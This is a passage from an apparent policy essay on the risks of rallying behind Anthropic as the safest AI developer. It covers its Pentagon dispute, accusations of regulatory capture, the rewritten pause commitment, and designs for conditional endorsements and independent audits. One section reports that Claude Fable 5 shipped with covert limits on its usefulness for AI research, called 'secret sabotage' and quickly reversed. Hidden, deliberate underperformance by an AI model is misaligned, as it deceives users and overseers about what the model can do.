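The Pentagon agreement could bring Anthropic at most about $100 million a year. The company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least twenty times as much, if the bans took full effect. Most of the lost revenue would have come from other customers. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug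 Administration.

Lin's March injunction stopped most of the damage, but the designation under the 2018 law still affects customers. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggest contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

Anthropic also saw gains. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that US downloads of the Claude app rose 37% on the day of the ban and another 51% the day after. These figures cover only two days of a consumer app's downloads and don't show how many people kept using it or paid. The government's lawyers cited news of Anthropic's growing revenue in April and June as evidence that the label had done no harm. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already in force. The revenue growth is equally weak evidence that the dispute helped, since Anthropic also announced a much stronger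 model in April.

Anthropic also had unusual supporters. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for the company from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities.

### How a government could capture a developer

Anthropic's case shows several routes to political capture. Officials can threaten to withdraw a developer's contract. A procurement ban has a wider effect because it also scares off companies that sell to the government. The government could in principle use compulsory powers to take away the developer's choice altogether, though no court has decided whether it can use the Defense Production Act to make an AI company drop its safety limits.

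Cooperation on security is a gentler route to government influence over a developer. According to Lin, Anthropic briefed officials on its Mythos model in April and gave government partners access, only weeks after the government had called the company a threat. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using the model. Helping the government find software flaws is valuable, and the cooperation seems to have improved relations. But a developer that shares its most sensitive work with officials comes to depend on their goodwill.

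The improvement had conditions. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he trusted Anthropic because "They've done what we asked" (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Michael replied the next day that the company was still a supply chain risk. Curi also reports that personal differences with Amodei had worsened the conflict, and that Anthropic had given another founder, Tom Brown, a larger role in dealing with the White House. This may be ordinary diplomacy, but a government gains a little power over a company when it can influence who speaks for it.

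Government favour would probably make a developer more dependent on the government. Suppose a company earns 2 units of revenue from the government, 18 from government contractors, and 80 from everyone else. Losing the government contract would cost it 2, and a ban that also covered contractors would cost it up to 20. If the company values its safety limits at 30, it will refuse to drop them under either threat. Now suppose the government makes the company its preferred developer, and revenue grows to 20 from the government and 40 from contractors. The same ban would now cost up to 60, enough to make the company give in even though it cares about safety as much as before.

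| Income from | Before official favour | After official favour |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 2 | 20 |
| Government contractors | 18 | 40 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 80 |
| **Most that a ban could cost** | **20** | **60** |

These numbers are invented, and the government can also depend on a developer. If it can't replace the developer, the developer has bargaining power. Anthropic had some of this power in February, when it was the only company cleared for confidential work, and Trump did give the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. But the power lasted only until rivals signed their own agreements. A merged national project would have no such rivals, but officials would have an even stronger reason to control it, which adds to the worry about concentrated power.

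Support from ordinary customers, by contrast, makes it easier for the company to refuse. If income from everyone else doubled, the ban would threaten a smaller share of its business. A safety reputation may therefore protect a developer from capture if it attracts the public, but make capture more likely if it attracts the government.

### The opposite charge

Critics also accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or bending public rules to suit itself. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of where AI was heading. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state AI laws that he thought would hurt small companies.

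Amodei replied that Anthropic sells to thousands of small companies and would gain nothing by harming them. He pointed out that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups, since the law mainly burdened Anthropic and its largest rivals. But Anthropic could still benefit, because a company that already does most of what a law requires can comply more cheaply than competitors that have to start from nothing.

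Anthropic then began spending heavily on politics. In February 2026, two weeks before the Pentagon's ultimatum expired, it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group's main opponent is Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

The two sides opposed each other in a Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat. Public First's network backed Alex Bores, a state legislator known for his work on AI safety, and Leading the Future tried to defeat him. Bores lost to the early favourite, Micah Lasher. In *The Flood*, an essay on AI safety money in politics, Leicht mentions $19 million of spending for Bores and argues that the fight mostly taught politicians to avoid the subject. He thinks opponents can often undo a concentrated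 spending campaign with a fraction of the money because it attracts so much attention.

The accusation changed direction in October 2026, when *Politico* published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web. It would not have required the people who evaluate AI models to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a dangerous model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

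That last provision was awkward because Anthropic had funded one part of a coalition that was fighting measures to override state laws, and then circulated such a measure itself. Leicht describes how Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to the Public First network, had run advertisements against a member of Congress over a different bill, attacking it for overriding state laws.

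Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting too much regulation, while the safety advocates accused it of wanting too little. The second charge is closer to the usual meaning of capture, because a frontier developer gains more from a weak national law that replaces stricter state laws than from a law that binds only the largest companies. But circulating a draft is ordinary lobbying, and a bad first draft can come from carelessness. A safety reputation may lead legislators to examine such a draft less carefully than one from a company they distrust. It also makes safety advocates angrier when they think the draft is weak.

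### Does the world push back against anyone who gathers power?

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, offered a more general explanation for this hostility. He argued that people concerned about AI safety are "structurally power-seeking", meaning that they tend to act in ways that greatly increase their power, whatever their motives. They raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, favour people who share their concerns for jobs, and try to keep research and model weights secret.

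Outsiders can't easily check anyone's motives, so they watch for people gaining power and resist them. Ngo's examples included criticism of billionaire funding, hostile journalism, and a movement in favour of open-source AI. He expected the struggle to get harder as AI became more important, because people who are extremely good at winning power would join in. He recommended informing the public, supporting ways to prevent concentrated power, and caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than about whether they already worry about AI. He also warned that people who believe it is their job to ensure a good outcome are tempted to control everyone who might spoil the plan.

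If Ngo is right, rallying behind one developer is particularly risky because it openly concentrates money, talent and political influence in a single company whose intentions everyone else has to trust. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting to "seize veto power" over military operations. Ngo would expect that reaction, and Anthropic's stated reasons did not prevent it.

A reviewer who posted later beneath Ngo's essay argued that careful behaviour would not have helped much, because American voters have sorted themselves into such hostile camps that any prominent issue becomes partisan unless the country changes its electoral system. On this view, AI safety would attract enemies as it became better known, however modestly its supporters behaved. This argument has some merit, but it doesn't explain why officials treated OpenAI so differently from Anthropic in the same week.

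Leicht accepts that concentrated influence provokes a reaction, but he argues that rich AI employees will spend money on politics anyway, so they should spread it among many groups with different views and party loyalties. Opponents can easily campaign against a movement that consists of a few similar organisations. By the same reasoning, a movement that had put its hopes in one company would be an even easier target.

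Ngo acknowledged that nobody achieves anything without gathering some power, and that avoiding bad publicity can do more harm than the publicity itself. The Pentagon dispute also suggests a limit to his argument, because OpenAI and xAI were gathering money and influence too, and the Pentagon welcomed them. Officials objected when Anthropic used its position to refuse them something they wanted. Supporters of a careful developer want it to be able to refuse, so making the company more modest wouldn't be enough to remove this source of hostility.

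## How do rivals and critics respond to a developer named as safest?

Other AI companies can copy Anthropic's safety measures, dismiss its warnings or hire its staff, though they can't ban it from government work. Anthropic hopes they will copy its measures, which it calls a "race to the top". A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wants to make safety "something on which AI companies compete". If that works, a developer's reputation for safety does some good even when the developer isn't in the lead, because rivals have to become more careful to avoid looking worse.

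### Did other developers copy Anthropic's safety policy?

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, in September 2023. Other developers followed, but governments were pressing them for safety commitments over the same period:

| Date | Developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | | The White House obtains voluntary safety promises from seven companies |
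| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy | Britain prepares the first AI safety summit and asks companies for their safety policies |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a framework | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes a framework | Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish theirs by February 2025 |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes a framework and xAI a draft | The Seoul deadline arrives |
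| September 2025 | | California passes SB 53, which makes large developers publish frameworks |

No law required any of these documents when the companies published them, so legal requirements can't explain the sequence. Political pressure explains more of it, since Meta and xAI both published within about a week of the Seoul deadline. Fear of looking worse than Anthropic doesn't explain that timing well, because both companies had already looked worse for 16 months.

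OpenAI is the developer most likely to have copied Anthropic, because its policy came only three months after Anthropic's. But OpenAI had announced in October 2023, just before the British summit, that it was writing one. The evaluation group METR was also promoting such policies to several developers, so Anthropic and OpenAI may both have been responding to the same advice.

Imitation and regulation are also hard to separate because legislators borrowed from the companies. GovAI points out that the companies' frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Through these laws, Anthropic may have influenced companies that would never have copied it voluntarily. CA23 (2026), who calls Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, still thinks the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

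OpenAI seems to have copied Anthropic more directly twice in 2026. It restricted access to GPT-5.4-Cyber about a week after Anthropic restricted Mythos, and in September Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment about evaluators. OpenAI may have had its own reasons for restricting a model that was good at hacking, but Altman's promise explicitly responded to Anthropic's.

Companies can also follow each other in loosening their restrictions. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Once one company accepts such work, the others lose contracts if they refuse it.

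### Ridicule, recruitment and speed

A rival with poor grades can dispute the grading. After the July index put Mistral last, the company told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the method penalised open models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. It also said it was risky for a handful of companies to decide behind closed doors what was safe for everyone. These objections are reasonable, although users who can add safety controls can also remove them.

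Others treat the leader's warnings as marketing. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that people seeking regulatory capture were using dubious studies to scare everyone into regulating open models out of existence. Meta had built its AI strategy on open models, so it had an interest in the argument too.

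Rivals can also leave the developer named as safest isolated. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported in July that Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter, led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urging Washington not to restrict models with downloadable weights. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign. The dispute was about a policy, but a company that often argues for caution will be isolated more often.

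Poaching has mostly worked in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. Some people do move to OpenAI. In February 2026, it hired a safety specialist from Anthropic as its head of preparedness, who oversees its work on severe risks. The hire may have made OpenAI safer.

There is little evidence that rivals sped up because of Anthropic's reputation, as opposed to its products. The reputation may have done more to speed up Anthropic itself. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that people who think Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. Zarkesh, who left Anthropic in 2026, says the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities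 research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier as desirable.

This is one former employee's account, but supporters could easily reason the same way. Anyone who backs a company because it is the safest has a motive to excuse whatever it does to stay ahead.

### The agreement to share information

On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, announced plans to tell each other about Chinese attempts to copy their models. According to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a Foundation for Defense of Democracies brief, they would do this through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023.

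This kind of cooperation could reduce displacement, in which a copier that loses its accounts at one developer opens new ones at another, as Zhipu reportedly did when Fable's safeguards spoiled its data. If the developers share what they know about suspicious accounts, the second may recognise the copier. The rivals also had to do little under the plan, since none had to slow down or give up a product.

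OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that they tested only publicly released models, perhaps because sharing unreleased ones would have worried regulators. He also argues that collaboration can reduce hostility between companies, which makes the leader safer in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

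### Why a joint pause could be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause might be the most useful safety measure available, but it is one of the hardest to defend in court. Companies that agree to stop developing certain models are agreeing to limit output, as a cartel does. Even OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful project and start assisting it might break the law if OpenAI carried it out.

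Sharing information about threats is less risky. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to break competition law. But FDD points out that the agencies made an exception for information that reveals business details or affects prices, and developers tracking copiers may need to exchange a lot of data about their users.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

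The subscribers will have to show an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel behaviour by competitors isn't enough on its own for such a case to proceed. But a race to the top can look a lot like an agreement. If one chief executive announces a costly safety measure and another publicly promises to match it, a lawyer can present the exchange as an offer and an acceptance.

Altman is right that a company can test its models, strengthen its safeguards and publish what it learns without anyone's permission. It can also pause by itself, so competition law is no excuse for doing nothing. The waiver Amodei wants matters for an agreement between companies to pause together, which would relieve the pressure to race more than one company pausing alone. He may not get it soon. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed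 a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and its allies attacked Anthropic's reputation with *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

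The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. They disagree about much else in AI. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. A few have links to Anthropic's rivals. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, for example, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI on safety. Max Tegmark also signed, although the institute he chairs ranks Anthropic first in its index, with only a C+.

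According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the center accuses Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as an advantage. The center also accuses Anthropic of dropping its promise of a unilateral pause and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

The signers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but they single out Anthropic because, they say, it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation to advance its commercial and political ambitions. This is the clearest case of a safety reputation attracting hostility, because the critics give the reputation as their reason.

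Some of the anger is more about Anthropic's capability than its reputation for safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". If they think so because Anthropic is closest to building self-improving AI, they would presumably say the same of any rival that overtook it.

Anthropic's replies have been general. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of AI that puts safety and humans at the center. In September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives", Anthropic claimed to have "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the signers, who complain that the whole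 industry is unsafe and that only Anthropic advertises otherwise.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also thinks being better than the competition isn't enough. Writing as So8res (2026), he argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that anyone who sets out to build superintelligence because others would do it less safely must also do everything possible to change the situation that makes this seem necessary. He thinks Amodei falls short of that by playing down the danger in interviews. Anthropic could answer that it has lobbied for regulation and asked for permission to discuss a slowdown, so the disagreement is partly about how much a company should sacrifice before it can say it had no choice.

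### What happened to the promise to pause

The charge about pausing is the easiest to check because Anthropic publishes its policy. The company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. But the promise was not absolute even before 2026, because from October 2024 a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was already creating a serious risk without equivalent safeguards.

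Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, made the promise depend much more on competitors. The new commitments to delay concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. The last row of this table is not in Anthropic's list but follows from the others:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
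|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their level of safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
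| A close race in which some competitor can't make a strong safety argument | No promise to delay |

Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument has some force, but it means that one careless competitor can release Anthropic from its promise. Because several companies are nearly level in the lead, the situation in the last row is also the most likely.

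Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead matters most to anyone thinking of backing the company, and Anthropic retained its commitments about competitors in the version it published in July. But Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant. CA23 forecasts a lead of less than a month, which would leave little time for safety research.

The change may also have weakened the race to the top. Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. A rival that had copied the original policy to look responsible could now drop it without looking worse than the company known for safety.

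### Could anyone make Anthropic keep its word?

Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute and signed the November statement, doubts that Anthropic's governance would hold its leaders to a promise that required sacrifice. He argues that early investors, including Dustin Moskovitz, left talks with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said did push the frontier. Some employees have replied that staying behind the frontier was a strategy at the time and never a formal commitment.

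Samin also noted that the agreement setting out investors' rights was not public, so outsiders couldn't tell whether directors appointed by Anthropic's independent trust could dismiss Amodei. People familiar with the leaders' thinking told him that the exact wording of the safety policy had little influence on decisions. Outsiders can't check that claim, but it is easier to believe because Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment.

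The founders' voting majority, which protects Anthropic from impatient shareholders, does nothing for people whose main worry is the founders.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in 2025, accepts much of the criticism and still defends working there. He thinks the technology has at least a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity's future, that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that no developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence. But he argues that if Anthropic closed, its competitors would carry on, and the world would lose a company that studies the safety of the most capable models and can tell officials about the dangers from direct experience.

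Carlsmith now works for Anthropic, the company he is defending, but his argument doesn't depend on Anthropic being entirely trustworthy. A company can break some promises and still leave the world safer than it would otherwise be. The argument fails if the harm Anthropic does by speeding up the AI race outweighs the benefit of its safety research and its influence on policy, and nobody has a good way to measure either the harm or the benefit.

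### Does the label bring closer scrutiny?

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on its usefulness for AI research. Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the next day that the company had backed down. Fortune (2026) described the anger in the context of Anthropic's public identity as the developer that puts safety first.

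The "safest" label may have made the reaction worse, but a rival had faced a similar one. In September 2025, ChatGPT users were furious to discover that OpenAI was switching some emotional conversations to a stricter model without telling them. People seem to dislike hidden restrictions whichever company imposes them.

Developers with poor safety grades also attract scrutiny, but usually after visible harm. Regulators in several countries investigated xAI in January 2026 after Grok produced sexualised images of real people. Critics also fault Anthropic for not living up to what it has said about itself, a criticism that a company can mostly avoid by promising very little.

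This extra scrutiny is mostly good for the public. Critics got the hidden limits on Fable reversed within about a day, and they read each new version of Anthropic's safety policy closely enough to notice when the company removes a promise. Anthropic gets bad publicity as a result and may lose recruits. But rivals may also learn to promise less. If two developers drop the same safeguard and only the one that had promised to keep it suffers, the other will see little reason to make promises. Critics can reduce this problem by treating a missing commitment as seriously as a broken one.

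### How OpenAI's reputation outlived the facts

In its nonprofit days, OpenAI had a reputation much like Anthropic's. In February 2019, it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator that is very weak by today's standards, because it feared people would misuse it. It released the model nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Jack Clark made the public case for holding GPT-2 back. He later co-founded Anthropic, which restricted Mythos for similar reasons.

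Some people inside OpenAI lost confidence in its commitment to safety well before the public did. Seven former employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and several people who worked there told Nolan that the founders had left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough. In July 2023, OpenAI still pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. When Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned the following May, he wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", as Felstead recounts. Leike joined Anthropic, OpenAI disbanded the team, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

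Outsiders who relied on OpenAI's name could therefore have been about three years behind people who worked there. Departures from Anthropic matter for the same reason. Coxon and Zarkesh both left in 2026 with concerns about its direction, but two researchers from a company of more than 5,000 are weaker evidence than a group that included senior leaders and left to start a rival. Zarkesh writes that few people leave Anthropic, which may be because staff trust the company or because they don't want to give up very valuable shares.

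A bad reputation can also be out of date. Someone who still judges OpenAI by Leike's resignation might give it too little credit for its training pause in August 2026.

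## Can support be given in ways that expose the developer less?

Most people who trusted OpenAI in 2019 had never said what would make them stop, so when the company changed, they had no agreed point at which to withdraw their support. Supporters of a careful developer today can set that point in advance. They can also choose a form of support that draws less hostility, but no form removes every danger. Effective support improves the developer's models, which makes them more attractive to thieves even if the support was given quietly. Supporters have more control over publicity and official favour, which matter more to critics and politicians than to thieves.

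### Six ways to back a careful developer

The simplest way to support a developer is to endorse it by name and attach no conditions. Respected researchers and funders announce that they want a particular company to lead, and others can follow without negotiation. This probably does the most to extend the company's lead, but it does nothing to reduce targeting and gives rivals and hostile officials a single name to attack. If the company later drops a safeguard, its supporters have to keep quiet or admit they misjudged it.

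A conditional endorsement also names one company, but the supporters publish what the company must do to keep their support and what would end that support. Some people will hesitate to join a company whose endorsement might lapse within a year, so the company gains a little less. But critics who call the company a hypocrite have something definite to check, and a condition on security can make theft harder. This approach fails if nobody enforces the conditions.

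Rankings grade every company, so ranking one first doesn't commit anyone to wanting it in charge. They help recruits and investors choose between companies, and they put some pressure on those at the bottom. They do little to lengthen a company's lead, especially when the top scores are close. Dating the rankings and keeping the criteria fixed lets readers see who has improved, but companies learn to satisfy fixed criteria, and the criteria go out of date as models change. Detailed security grades could help a thief find the company with the weakest security, so a ranking organisation should probably share those only with the companies.

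Supporters can instead endorse a standard that any developer can meet. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Competition among the certifiers could produce better methods but could also reward leniency, so Ball includes safeguards against falling standards.

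A common standard can raise the security of the least protected developer, which matters most when a thief would accept any frontier model. It gives no company a longer lead, however, and getting companies to join is difficult. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They expected compulsory government standards to achieve the highest security and voluntary industry certification to achieve much less, because strict requirements would put companies off joining. Even the industry-run schemes they examined relied on powers that a government had authorised.

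Backing several developers protects supporters if one company goes wrong, and it leaves officials and rivals without an obvious favourite to attack. The US government already spreads its testing this way. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. But supporters who help several companies equally may keep the race close, and they give a state more places to steal a first-rate model from. If a state has a 20% chance of stealing from each of three equally good developers, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 49% chance of getting at least one model.

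Supporters can invest, take jobs or give advice without praising the company in public. The company still gains most of the money and talent, but rivals feel no pressure to match its safety record. Activists and politicians have less to react to until somebody reveals the support, and then they object to the secrecy too.

| Form of support | Coordination benefit that survives | Targeting it reduces | Likely failure |
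|---|---|---|---|
| Naming one developer | Longest lead | None | The company changes and supporters stay silent |
| Conditional endorsement | Most of the lead; some control over its use | Theft, if security improves; some charges of hypocrisy | Nobody enforces the conditions |
| Dated rankings | Better-informed recruits and investors; pressure on the worst | Some political hostility | Companies work to the criteria |
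| Open standards | A higher minimum for everyone, but no longer lead | Theft from weak developers; resentment of a favourite | Weak standards or few members |
| Backing several | Insurance against one company going wrong | Political attacks on a favourite | A closer race; more models worth stealing |
| Private support | Money and staff | Symbolic and political attacks, while it stays private | Exposure, or promises nobody can check |

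Supporters can combine these approaches. For example, a group could endorse one company on condition that it meets an open standard, and also help its rivals meet that standard.

### A conditional endorsement in full

Suppose a group of researchers and funders endorses one developer for twelve months. They encourage people to work there and pay for some of its safety research in quarterly instalments. The endorsement expires unless they decide to renew it.

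| Area | Example condition | Who checks | What ends the endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | RAND's level 3 from the first day; level 4 before training a model that could automate AI research | Outside testers who try to steal the weights | A critical weakness that the company doesn't fix in time |
| Outside audit | The auditor can interview staff and inspect logs; the company reports serious incidents within 72 hours | An auditor whom the supporters choose and pay | Refusing access or hiding an incident |
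| Governance | 60 days' public notice before weakening a safety policy; a published account of who can dismiss the chief executive | Lawyers with access to the company's documents | Weakening the policy without notice |
| Use of the lead | If the lead exceeds four months, half of it goes to safety work before the next major training run | A panel with no financial stake in the company | Starting the run early |

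The security condition requires more than any leading developer has publicly promised, so the endorsement might have to wait. The condition also has to specify more than a RAND security level. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures in RAND's levels 2 to 4 with existing government and industry standards, and found no explicit standard for several important ones, including practice attempts to steal the weights. The supporters would have to write down what the testers should try and what counts as passing.

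Under the condition on the lead, a panel that estimated the lead at six months would expect a three-month delay. The company could not decide for itself that its lead was too small to matter, which Anthropic can do under its revised pause commitment. If Anthropic's lead is less than a month, as CA23 forecasts, the condition would have no effect for now, and supporters would get more from the other three conditions. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development, but someone would still have to estimate how far behind the other companies were. One company's promise to its supporters should carry much less risk under competition law than an agreement among rivals to pause.

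Suppose that on 1 March the testers discover that a contractor can copy the weights without a second person's approval. They tell the company and the supporters' panel privately, because thieves could use a public announcement to steal the weights. In the government-run scheme that Mitch and colleagues sketch, a company would have 30 days to fix a critical security failure and 90 days to fix a moderate one. On that timetable, the testers try again on 31 March. If they can no longer copy the weights this way, the supporters report that the company had a critical weakness and fixed it, without giving details.

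If the testers succeed again, the supporters suspend the endorsement. They stop recommending the company to recruits and hold back the next payment. If the weakness is still there on 30 May, the endorsement ends, and the company needs a fresh audit to regain it. Thieves can infer from even a vague notice of suspension that something is wrong, but if the supporters said nothing, people would keep joining the company because of an endorsement that no longer held.

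If the company starts a training run early, the supporters should announce the breach and suspend the endorsement the same day, because a month's grace would let it finish much of the work.

Supporters also need to avoid conditions that conflict with government contracts. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A condition that required the developer to withdraw a model from the military after a breach could therefore cause another dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon. Conditions on security and future training are safer for the company.

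### What ratings and audits have achieved elsewhere

Indonesia's government began rating factories on water pollution in 1995, on a five-colour scale from gold to black. It told poor performers their ratings privately and gave them six months to improve before it published their names. The economists Jorge García, Thomas Sterner and Shakeb Afsah estimated in 2007 that the programme reduced two standard measures of water pollution by about 32%. The response was strongest among plants with poor records.

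The Future of Life Institute's index shows no such pattern so far. Of the eight companies it graded in both December 2025 and July 2026, only Meta's score rose, and most of the lowest scorers fell further. Seven months is a short time, and the companies might have done worse without the index. But Indonesia's ratings came from a government that could also punish polluters, and water pollution is far easier to measure than AI safety.

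Companies can corrupt certification by choosing and paying their own auditors. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat did this, and their pollution auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan gave some of the plants randomly assigned auditors, who were paid a fixed fee from a common fund. The researchers also rechecked some of the readings and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

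That result is why the supporters choose and pay the auditor in the example. But supporters who have praised a company may also want it to pass. A fund that several groups pay into, including some of the company's critics, would be more independent.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and proposes stationing independent examiners inside AI companies, as federal regulators do at large financial institutions and nuclear plants. Examiners could see decisions as the company made them, whereas an annual auditor mostly sees the records kept afterward. But they would add to the number of insiders with access to secrets, and the company would have to vet them as carefully as its own staff.

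### Should security come first?

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes licensing frontier models. Before training a very large model, a developer would have to show a regulator that agreed safety and security measures were in place. Tests of whether the finished model was safe to release would come later. Security measures need to be in place before release because a thief can steal a model as soon as it exists.

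The same reasoning applies to endorsement. In the earlier example of a profit-seeking thief, support raised the value of a developer's models from 100 to 144, and the developer needed to raise its defence from 25 to 61 to keep its expected loss the same. The order of those two changes makes a large difference in the meantime:

| Order | Chance of a successful theft after the first step | After both steps |
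|---|---|---|
| Endorse, then improve security | 58% | 35% |
| Improve security, then endorse | 22% | 35% |

Both orders lead to the same result, but the first leaves the developer badly exposed until the security work is finished. The difference in exposure may be smaller in practice, because new staff need time to improve the models.

Waiting is also risky, because a less careful company may take the lead while the careful one rebuilds its networks. Requiring security that can stop every state would delay endorsement indefinitely, since RAND's researchers don't think anyone can do that yet. It seems more sensible to match each increase in support to a level of security that the developer has already reached. Supporters could begin by privately paying for an outside security test, endorse the company publicly once it passes, and wait until it reaches the next level before encouraging large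 numbers of researchers to join. The leading developers are already targets, so they have reason to start the security work whether or not an endorsement follows.

### Who would pay?

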